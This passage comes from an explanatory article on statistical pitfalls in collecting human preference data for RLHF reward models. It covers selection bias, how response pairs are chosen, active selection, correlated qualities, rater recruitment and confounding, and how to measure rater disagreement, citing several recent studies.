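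The same mathematics applies to reward models, but the consequences depend on what distinguishes the "first" response from the "second". If they differ only in their position on the screen, the case-control result still holds. Suppose 60% of judgements remain in the data when the left-hand response wins and 40% remain when the right-hand one wins, and that 73% of people prefer a to b. Out of 1,000 judgements with a on the left, 438 wins and 108 losses for a remain. Out of another 1,000 with a on the right, 292 wins and 162 losses remain. In total, a has 730 wins and 270 losses, so it wins exactly 73% of the recorded comparisons. This kind of selection therefore does not bias the reward if developers randomise the order. Otherwise, they can add an intercept for position during training and drop it afterwards, as long as position still varies separately from the features that matter.

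If a property of the text distinguishes the two responses, the constant goes into the reward. For example, if the longer answer is called "first", the intercept is the length bonus. An epidemiologist can usually ignore the intercept because the study is about the slope, but a reward model includes it in the score the policy learns from. The rewards for other features, such as accuracy, are still correct if every answer is either long or short, the ratio depends only on whether the long one won, and the model has a term for length. If the ratio also varies with accuracy, tone or the kind of prompt, those effects are biased too.

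If developers know the ratio for each comparison, they can correct the distortion even when the ratio varies. They fit the recorded choices with σ( r(a) − r(b) + ln(s1/s0) ), then use r alone for scoring. In the example with long and short answers, the added term accounts for the 0.41 and the fitted length bonus is zero. Developers can instead weight each comparison by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Neither method works if one of the two probabilities is zero, because then one of the outcomes never appears in the data. Developers can know the ratio when they design the filter and count what it removes. When users decide whether to give feedback, the ratio depends on people who gave none, so developers have to estimate it from other evidence.

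## Which responses are put side by side

Of the factors, developers control the response distribution P(a, b | x) most directly, because they choose which models write the responses and which two a person reads. As long as these choices do not depend on which response wins, they do not bias a reward model of the right form. But they determine which preferences the model can learn from the data, and how precisely.

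The simplest way to make a pair is to give one model the same prompt twice. The two responses usually differ because language models pick each word partly at random, with a setting called the temperature controlling how random the picks are. If that model is the policy, the responses also resemble those the reward model will later score. Developers who want a wider range of quality and style draw the responses from several models. Others prompt one model to write several different responses at once. With any of these methods, developers can generate more responses than people have time to read, then use the current reward model to choose which pairs people compare, such as those whose outcome it cannot predict.

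### What one comparison can teach

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, where z_k(a) is the amount of feature k in response a and w_k is its weight. The reward gap then depends only on how the two responses differ:

r(a) − r(b) = Σₖ w_k · ( z_k(a) − z_k(b) ).

If both responses are equally formal, the weight on formality drops out, and the person's choice carries no information about it. Statisticians measure what an observation reveals about an unknown weight by its Fisher information. If the other weights are known, one comparison provides

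information about w_k = p(1 − p) · ( z_k(a) − z_k(b) )²,

where p is the probability that a wins. Information adds up across comparisons, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons, but one response is formal and the other informal in only 200 of them, and people are roughly evenly split. The standard error of the formality bonus is then about 0.14, the same as if the developer had collected just those 200. If every pair differed in formality, it would be 0.02. If no pair did, there would be no overlap and therefore no estimate at all.

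The formula also shows that how informative a pair is depends on how much the responses differ, as well as how evenly they split people. The term p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, but two identical responses also split people evenly, and comparing them provides no information. When only one feature varies, a comparison gives the most information about its weight at a reward gap of about 2.4, where people choose the higher-reward response 92% of the time. Smaller gaps are less informative because the responses differ too little, and much larger ones because the choice is almost certain in advance.

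### Many models with similar answers

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that drawing responses from many models does not guarantee variety in the values those responses express. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each. One response was a language model's default answer, and the researchers had curated the other three to express different values.

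The values came from two dimensions of the World Values Survey, an international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

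Sets of four responses sampled independently from one model included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. If the chance were the same for every prompt, about 4% of single responses would be traditional. Fewer than one in twelve random pairs would then contrast a traditional response with another kind, and a developer would need more than 20 responses per prompt to find a traditional one 60% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since more random word choice need not produce more varied values.

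Zhang and colleagues got better results by asking a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes all four in the same output, so once it has written a secular answer, another secular answer becomes less likely. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither.

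Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn these preferences. PRISM is an earlier preference dataset with responses from 21 language models and a demographically balanced group of annotators. Four standard training methods all had trouble steering a model towards any of the four values when they used PRISM's original responses. All four did much better with responses that one model had written under the diversity instruction. The AI judge that classified the models' responses was 80% to 91% accurate on labelled examples, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The two dimensions are also coarse. Zhang and colleagues chose coarse ones because a dataset that misses such large differences will probably miss subtler ones too.

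### Finding out what a dataset can measure

Value surveys help only if the developer already knows which differences to look for. Movva and colleagues designed a three-step method for finding such differences in the data.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild this difference from 32 learned features, using only about four of them for any one pair. This limit pushes each feature towards capturing one recognisable kind of difference.
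2. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second language model then sees 300 other pairs and judges, from the description alone, which response has more of the feature. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature is related to people's choices, holding the difference in word count constant. The result is a change in win rate, for example 15 percentage points more for responses with emojis.

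The features that remain after the second step are the dataset's measurable preferences. The first two steps use no labels, so a developer can run both on candidate pairs before paying anyone to judge the pairs. The third step finds the expressed preferences.

The features explain much, but not all, of the annotators' choices. Across the datasets, they improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, against 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method is poor at detecting correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to encode, so the researchers removed questions with objectively right answers. They also warn that a short description seldom captures a feature completely, and advise users to read the underlying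 examples.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected with negatively correlated sampling. Both projects instructed annotators to start conversations that touch on values, but the responses vary in different ways in the two datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
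|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Answers a prompt about abortion with substantive information | +11 | 4% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Recommends places off the beaten path | −7 | 13% |
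| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 | 13% |

PRISM's pairs mostly differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. A reward model can learn from them how people want a chatbot to handle a question about abortion, but it can learn much less about which substantive answers they prefer. Community Alignment's pairs differ more in what the responses recommend. Style still matters there, as responses in paragraphs had a win rate 48 points lower than responses in bullet points. The two datasets also differ in their annotators and prompts, so this comparison alone can't prove that the sampling method caused the contrast. But the coverage experiment by Zhang and colleagues held the prompts fixed and found the same kind of effect.

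Deliberately varying the responses can also create problems, as the figure for sustainability shows. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so the annotators were apparently rejecting answers that strayed from the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who ask about it. To tell whether annotators object to irrelevance or to sustainability itself, a developer needs pairs in which sustainability is relevant to the prompt and only one response discusses it.

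### Qualities that usually favour the same response

Two qualities that both vary across pairs can still be hard to tell apart if the response that is better on one is nearly always better on the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters using UltraFeedback, whose responses come with scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. In each pair, they labeled the response with the higher reward as preferred instead of asking people to choose, so they knew exactly what a reward model should learn.

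The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each from these pairs. The sets differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness correlated with the gap in instruction-following. The reward models received only the texts and the labels, not the scores. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

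| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy where the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation, presumably because an advantage on one quality partly cancels a disadvantage on the other and leaves a small gap. The effect of the correlation is therefore the drop from 64.5% to 57.8% within the last column. On familiar data the drop is only 1.7 points.

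An ordinary held-out test comes from the same collection, so it has the same correlation as the training data. If the two gaps follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the qualities conflict in a share of pairs equal to

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The two qualities favour different responses in 50% of test pairs when ρ is 0 but only 14% when ρ is 0.9. A loss of 6.7 points on that 14% lowers overall accuracy by about one point, which a developer could easily overlook. In the other 86%, both qualities favour the same response, so a reward model can pick the better response even if its weights are badly wrong. Those wrong weights can still affect the policy, because training can lead it to improve one quality at the expense of the other.

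The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so moderately strong correlations occur in real collections. More data would help in principle. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two predictors multiplies the number of observations needed for a given precision by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.7 at 0.63 and 5.3 at 0.9. Changing the pairs is more efficient than collecting more of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating two responses to the same prompt that differ in a single factor, so that any preference between them must come from that factor. Conflicting pairs also make a better test set, because a wrong weight produces a wrong answer on them. The experiment used computed labels and only two qualities. With human raters and dozens of entangled qualities, a developer may not know which conflicting pairs to create.

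### Comparisons between similar models

A standard reward model also assumes that a given difference in reward has the same effect on choices in every pair. The economist Gérard Debreu gave a reason to doubt this in 1960. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in a few details, so listeners who compare them focus on those details and choose the slightly better one quite consistently. If they compare either recording with a different kind of music, their choices depend on taste and are less predictable.

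Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this pattern in Chatbot Arena, the website now called LMArena. Its leaderboard gives each language model a single Bradley-Terry score s. They added a multiplier k for pairs of related models:

log-odds of model i beating model j = k · ( sᵢ − sⱼ ).

For unrelated models k is 1, and a k above 1 means the votes are more lopsided than the two scores imply. The data covered 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, of which 1.14 million remained after the researchers removed ties and rarely compared pairs. They estimated k at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For instance, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of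 their 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Voters call a tie more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). When the researchers counted each tie as half a win, the three multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. In that set, how similarly two models worded their answers predicted how decisive the votes were, and family relationships added little to that prediction. In the 2024 votes for which the researchers had the answers, family relationships still mattered after accounting for wording.

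Reward models often learn from two samples of one policy, which are more closely related than the outputs of any two models on the leaderboard. But a leaderboard scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt, so the leaderboard result may not apply to reward models. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran a test on an older dataset, collected for a 2020 project on learning to summarise from human feedback. It contains 177,467 usable comparisons by paid labellers of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. For two summaries from the same policy, k was 1.17 over the whole dataset, relative to comparisons of a human summary with a model's. In the training part alone it was 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.08. Among summaries by models, people judged similar ones less decisively, the opposite of the pattern in the Arena votes, and the researchers call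 the test inconclusive.

If the effect exists for reward models, the same difference in quality would produce a larger reward gap between two samples from one policy than between responses from different models. The scale of the fitted rewards would then depend on how many pairs of each kind the developer collected. The ranking of responses might change little, since correcting the Arena scores moved no model by more than three places.

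The implication is firmer for a developer testing whether a new version of a model beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 direct votes between the two gave a win-rate estimate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Votes comparing the new version with unrelated models left an error of at least 2.5 points, however many the developer collected.

### When the policy supplies the next candidates

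When developers alternate between collecting comparisons and training, they often sample each round's response pairs from the latest policy. The pairs therefore depend on what earlier reward models rewarded.

This loop can correct mistakes. Suppose the first reward model gives long answers too large a bonus, and the policy starts to produce rambling answers. If the next pairs contrast a rambling answer with a slightly less rambling one, people will pick the shorter one, and the bonus will shrink. But if the policy writes every answer at the same excessive length, the new comparisons can't show that people prefer shorter ones.

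Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of such a loop. In each round, a small policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model stood in for the human raters. This let the researchers measure overoptimisation, where a policy scores well on the learned reward without a matching gain in the simulated raters' judgement. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the raters' preferences. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

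Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds was the best way to combine the data, and did far better than using only the latest round. A likely reason is that the old pairs preserve contrasts that the new policy no longer produces. Wolf and colleagues also warn that a policy that continues training from where the previous round ended may lose so much variety that later rounds achieve little. Restarting from the original model each time was more robust but limited how far the policy could be optimised. The raters were simulated and never tired or disagreed, and the policy had only 410 million parameters, so a real loop may correct itself less reliably.

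### Choosing pairs actively

In active selection, a developer uses the current reward model to decide which pairs people should judge. The idea goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues that helped establish RLHF. They trained several reward models and collected judgements on the pairs where the models disagreed most. They found that this made performance worse on some tasks, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recounts.

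A reward model may be uncertain about a pair of responses for two reasons. It may have been trained on too few similar pairs, in which case a new label helps. Or people may be divided over which response is better, in which case the prediction should stay near 50% no matter how many labels the developer collects. A rule that selects pairs only because their predictions are near 50% will keep choosing pairs that divide people.

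*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing which two responses to put side by side. For every prompt, 30 models from 12 families each wrote a response, a rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers trained a reward model and a chatbot on each rule's dataset and measured the improvement over the same starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

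| How the rule picks the pair | Gain of the reward model | Mean gain of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two responses that are each likely to be the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| A likely best response and a likely worst one | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Always the same small model and large model | 0.100 | 0.137 |

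The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for chatbots as noise. By that standard, choosing comparisons for uncertainty was no better than choosing at random for reward models and clearly worse for chatbots, while choosing comparisons with large predicted gaps helped both. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap comparisons outperformed chatbots trained on 60,000 random ones. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the most informative comparison was one that people settle the same way 92% of the time. Always pairing the same two models produced good chatbots but the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity.

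*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that when the current policy writes all the candidates, active selection does not consistently beat random choice on tasks that test harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random choice. The clearest exception was a small model prone to collapse during harmlessness training. With random pairs, it lost an average of around 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks because some runs failed badly, while the runs with active selection lost almost nothing.

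Both studies tested rules that favour large gaps, so their results probably differ partly because of the candidates. Responses from thirty models of very different ability vary much more than several samples from one policy. Both studies used AI judges and fairly small models, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule.

Other evidence suggests that active choice helps when labels are scarce. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapted the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which matches players with similar records. This beat random pairing on small labelling budgets. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a method that, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, produced reward models that were better at picking responses from sets of eight than those trained with rival active methods. Its lead was smaller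 over D-optimal design, which chooses comparisons for the information they jointly provide about all the weights. A developer who knows which preference to learn can also target it. Movva and colleagues tried to predict whether individual annotators liked paragraphs or lists. When an annotator had judged only a few conversations, choosing those that differed most in this respect improved predictions more than choosing at random.

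Choosing pairs with large overall gaps has a drawback, however. Every quality of the responses contributes to the overall gap, which makes it a collider, so selecting on it can make the gaps in separate qualities correlated. Suppose the gaps in truthfulness and instruction-following are independent, normally distributed and equally important. If a developer keeps only the half of the pairs with the largest overall gap, the correlation between the two rises from 0 to 0.30. Keeping only the top tenth raises it to 0.63, the level that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in UltraFeedback. Selecting pairs this way does not bias a reward model of the right form, but with limited data it makes the two qualities harder to tell apart and removes many of the pairs that would expose the problem. The benchmark results suggest that the benefits can outweigh this drawback, and a developer can reduce it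 by reserving part of the labelling budget for pairs in which the qualities conflict.

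## Who writes the prompts and who judges the answers

Recorded comparisons reflect both the people who write the prompts and the people who choose between the responses. In many collections these are the same people, so a reward model can fail to separate what a kind of question calls for from what the people who ask it like.

### Where raters come from

Developers hire contractors, recruit workers on crowdsourcing platforms, pay specialists such as doctors or programmers, invite visitors to a public website to vote, or commission a survey firm to recruit a national sample. Each method selects different kinds of people.

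OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, and chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. According to Coyne, OpenAI tended to turn down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. It also compared applicants' rankings of responses with the researchers' own, and graded the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. This screening suits the researchers' stated aim of aligning the model to their own preferences.

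Testing applicants on how often they agree with the researchers can greatly change who gets hired. Suppose half of the applicants would agree with the researchers on 80% of test items and the other half on 60%. If the test has 20 items and the pass mark is 15, 80% of the first group pass but only 13% of the second. The first group then makes up 86% of the people hired.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote. It did not screen them for agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. This avoids selecting workers directly by which responses they prefer, although people who write sophisticated prompts may also have unusual tastes.

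Zhang and colleagues hired the raters for Community Alignment through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The raters went through training and attention tests, and people audited their written explanations. The researchers used the polling company YouGov for a separate survey of 15,000 people. YouGov matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States.

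The operators of public voting sites know much less about their raters. The French government opened one such site, compar:IA, in October 2024. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026. Visitors are unpaid and don't need an account, and the site collects no information on their age, occupation or education. Its operators therefore can't tell which groups account for a result, or weight the votes to match the French population.

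They do know that schools and universities use the site heavily. Science, technology and education make up 32% of the topics, and a national digital-skills programme expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Visitors know that the government may publish their prompts, so they probably hold back confidential questions about work, law or health. Visitors also choose whether to vote, which is a separate source of selection.

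| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Median per rater | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500, including 473 in balanced US and UK samples | 27,172 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, including 2,215 in balanced samples from five countries | 233,319 | 67 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| compar:IA | Unknown | Over 250,000 | Unknown | Usually 1, the prompt's author |

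"Balanced" here refers only to age, gender and ethnicity. Two samples can match on all three and still differ in politics, religion or experience with chatbots.

The 115 people behind HH-RLHF supplied an average of almost 1,500 comparisons each, but the small number of people is probably not the main problem. Movva and colleagues fitted a model to Community Alignment that gives each rater a separate weight for a given feature. Raters differed most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists, where the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42. If a developer drew 115 people at random from that population and each contributed equally, the choice of people would give the average weight a standard error of 0.42/√115, or about 0.04. With 3,603 people it would be 0.007. The error with 115 people is about a tenth of the false length bonus of 0.41 in the earlier example of selection on the choice. Recruiting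 unusual people can do far more damage than recruiting few, although 115 people are too few to learn much about any small group among them.

### When the person who asks also judges

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate confounding with medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also like more technical answers. Let c stand for a type of person, and p(c) for the probability that someone of that type picks response a over response b. When people judge answers to their own prompts, the recorded win rate of a is

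Σ_c P(c | x) · p(c).

The weight P(c | x) is the share of type c among the people who ask question x. If the developer assigned prompts at random, the weight would be P(c), the share of type c among all raters.

Suppose doctors make up 20% of raters but write 90% of the questions about drug interactions. Doctors prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If raters judge answers to their own questions, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of comparisons, and its reward is 1.10 higher than the plain answer's. If questions are assigned to raters at random, it wins 40% of comparisons, and its reward is 0.41 lower.

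Either figure could be right. If the same mix of people keeps asking about drug interactions, 75% is an accurate measure of what they want. It becomes wrong if patients start asking the same questions, or if the reward model also favors technical terms in answers about everyday illness. Assigning judges at random also has a drawback, because most of them would never ask the question themselves and may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

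When each prompt has one rater and nobody records the rater's type, researchers can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the person asking it. Community Alignment offers a way around this because its raters judged answers to their own prompts and to prompts its researchers had set, and many people judged answers to the same prompts from the second group.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage from this kind of confounding using HH-RLHF, in which raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. An extended version of the dataset, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, adds synthetic labels so that every pair has one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This let the researchers set the probability, ρ, that the objective matched the kind of prompt. The two are unrelated at ρ = 0.5 and always match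 at ρ = 1, as in the original dataset.

The researchers built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ from 0.5 to 1, and trained three kinds of reward model on each. All the models received the rater's objective as an input, but not the kind of prompt.

- The base model feeds the text and the objective into a single network.
- The multi-head model first summarises the text without using the objective. Two separate outputs then turn the summary into a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score.
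- The adversarial model adds another network to the multi-head design, which tries to guess the objective from the summary. Training penalises summaries that make the guess easy, which should remove information about the kind of prompt.

The important test uses mismatched cases, such as a harmlessness judgement on an ordinary request. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| ρ in the training data | Base model | Multi-head model | Adversarial model |
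|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When confounding was total, the base model got just under 55% of mismatched cases right, compared with 64.1% of matched ones. The other two designs did slightly worse on the mismatched cases. Overlap failed because the training data contained no harmlessness judgements on ordinary requests, and no design could make up for that.

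With partial confounding, the new designs did help. At ρ = 0.8, the adversarial model beat the base model by 4.6 percentage points. But it was also 3.7 points better at ρ = 0.5, where there was no confounding to correct, so most of the advantage at ρ = 0.8 probably comes from a generally better design. Comparing it with the multi-head model better isolates the benefit of the adversarial part, which grew from 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5 to 2.7 at ρ = 0.8.

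Adding mismatched data made a bigger difference than changing the model. The adversarial model's score rose from 53.5% with no mismatched comparisons to 58.9% with 10% and 61.3% with 20%, about three quarters of the way to its score with fully random prompts. This suggests that a developer whose raters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves could gain a lot by sending a modest share of those prompts to other raters.

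The experiment was easier than collecting real feedback in one respect, because the reward models were given each rater's objective. A chatbot company seldom knows whether a user is a doctor or what that user wanted from the answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from demographic data and past use.

### Contrasts between rater populations

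Existing datasets differ greatly in what they reward. Refusing a request carries a 31-point penalty in LMArena, while complying with a violent or illegal one carries a 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues found that the datasets also differ on tone. Slang and informal language raise a response's win rate by 7 points on Reddit, and LMArena voters also strongly prefer an informal tone. Raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM penalise informality and jokes. Reddit users also like responses that take a critical stance and stress harms, but Community Alignment's raters dislike them.

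To make the datasets comparable, the researchers had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each one, and they held length constant. The contrasts still don't isolate the effect of who judged, because the tasks also differ. In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, crowd workers wrote prompts to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful answer, and the dataset records the other answer as preferred. Visitors to LMArena type a request, perhaps out of real interest, and vote for the answer they prefer. The same person could therefore mark down an answer for complying in the first task and for refusing in the second.

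Self-written prompts add to the difficulty because the person judging a refusal is the one whose request was refused. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests paired with unsafe answers. Other visitors might have rated these refusals higher.

The responses differ too, so the same feature can mean different things in different datasets. A joke in reply to a casual Reddit question is not much like one in reply to a PRISM prompt about abortion. The contrasts are good evidence that pooling these datasets gives a reward model conflicting signals, but weak evidence about differences between populations.

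Where the votes come from matters in practice. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena votes, and it picked the right response in only 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. Random guessing would score 25%.

### The same items with different raters

The YouGov survey has a cleaner design because it showed people in five countries the same prompts and responses, professionally translated. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle of both value scales, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. A developer who recruited from a single country would therefore still encounter much of this disagreement. Because the researchers deliberately chose contrasting responses, the survey provides little evidence about the pairs in an ordinary collection.

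Demographic differences can also be negligible. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters read short scenarios and chose between two actions, with ten people judging each scenario. Overall, raters chose the action that expressed a given trait over the one that went against it about half the time, and this rate was similar in every demographic group the researchers recorded. Groups with equal averages could still have opposite preferences on particular scenarios, and choosing an action is a different task from choosing a chatbot's answer. Still, the result suggests that a demographically balanced pool may not produce different labels from an unbalanced one.

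*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared how language models and people judge whether posts are harmful. The models, which came from Meta and Alibaba and had one to eight billion parameters, agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The pattern held across model sizes and companies. However, these were general language models, so the pattern could come from the text they learned from before anyone gave feedback.

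In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven openly available reward models. Elle gave each model a survey question as the prompt and each answer option as a possible response. Elle then used a standard formula, the softmax, to turn the model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey, and compared these percentages with real people's answers on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

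On questions from PRISM, the reward models' match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best. The match depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group, but the models tended to match the same groups better. On 493 questions from American opinion polls, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of groups. The correlation was highest for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and near zero for citizenship (0.05). The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme politics worst.

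Part of this pattern could come from the method. A reward model whose scores are close together yields nearly equal percentages for all options, so it will seem to match groups whose members are divided and mismatch groups whose members mostly agree, whatever their opinions are. People with extreme politics may be one of the groups that mostly agree. The study also can't show that raters caused the pattern, since the underlying language models may already have had these leanings. Elle did find that the pattern is hard to remove afterwards, because adding text to the prompt to steer a reward model towards a particular group had no reliable effect.

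### What pairwise choices hide about disagreement

If raters disagree, a developer would like to know whether they fall into distinct types. Pairwise choices may not contain this information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove it with a simple case. Suppose half of the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, and each person judges one pair. For a pair with reward gap d to one half and −d to the other, the longer answer wins

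½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½.

This holds for every pair, so the data look exactly as they would if nobody cared about length.

As a remedy, Chidambaram and colleagues propose having people choose among three responses. For example, suppose short, medium and long answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1, and half of the raters put a weight of 2 on length while the other half put a weight of −2. The raters still split evenly on every pair. But when they pick the best of the three, they choose the medium answer only 12% of the time, because each half favours an extreme. People indifferent to length would choose it a third of the time. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, and the features vary enough, researchers can recover the whole distribution of weights from such choices.

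The result assumes that the type of rater is unrelated to the prompt. Chidambaram and colleagues justify this by saying developers assign prompts at random, but in PRISM and on the public voting sites, raters write their own, so the mix of rater types changes from prompt to prompt. Community Alignment is closer to the ideal because its raters choose one response out of four and some of its prompts are set in advance.

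An even split can also arise without any types of rater. People may be unsure and answer almost at random, or they may see no difference and choose only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't tell these situations apart from lasting disagreement, however many the developer collects. Asking the same person twice helps. Their measure of lasting disagreement is

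τ = 2 × (disagreement between different raters − disagreement between one rater's two answers).

If two different raters disagree half the time, but individuals contradict themselves only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, and most of the disagreement is between people. If individuals also contradict themselves half the time, τ is zero. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference, which repeating questions does not. The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are related only through the rater's stable taste, so a rater who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it will make the disagreement look more lasting than it is.

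Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each question. Real datasets have between one and a few dozen, so a developer has to pool answers across questions, which is possible if the records show which comparisons came from the same person. Suppose one type of rater picks the longer answer 70% of the time, another type picks it 30% of the time, and both are equally common. If a rater picks the longer answer in a single comparison, there is a 70% chance that they belong to the first type. If they pick it in six out of eight comparisons, the chance is 97%.

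Chidambaram and colleagues use this kind of calculation to sort raters into types, then train a separate policy for each type. Movva and colleagues use the link between comparisons to estimate individual weights. They find that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, although the dataset as a whole shows a strong preference for lists.

HH-RLHF doesn't identify its raters, so nobody can apply these methods to it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing every rater's labels instead of a single combined label, so that later researchers can model disagreement that the original developers ignored. It also argues that raters should give ratings as well as comparisons, since a binary choice discards detail even when the rater is known.

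### Averaging, representing or personalising

Suppose the disagreement is real and lasting. Researchers dispute what a developer should do about it.

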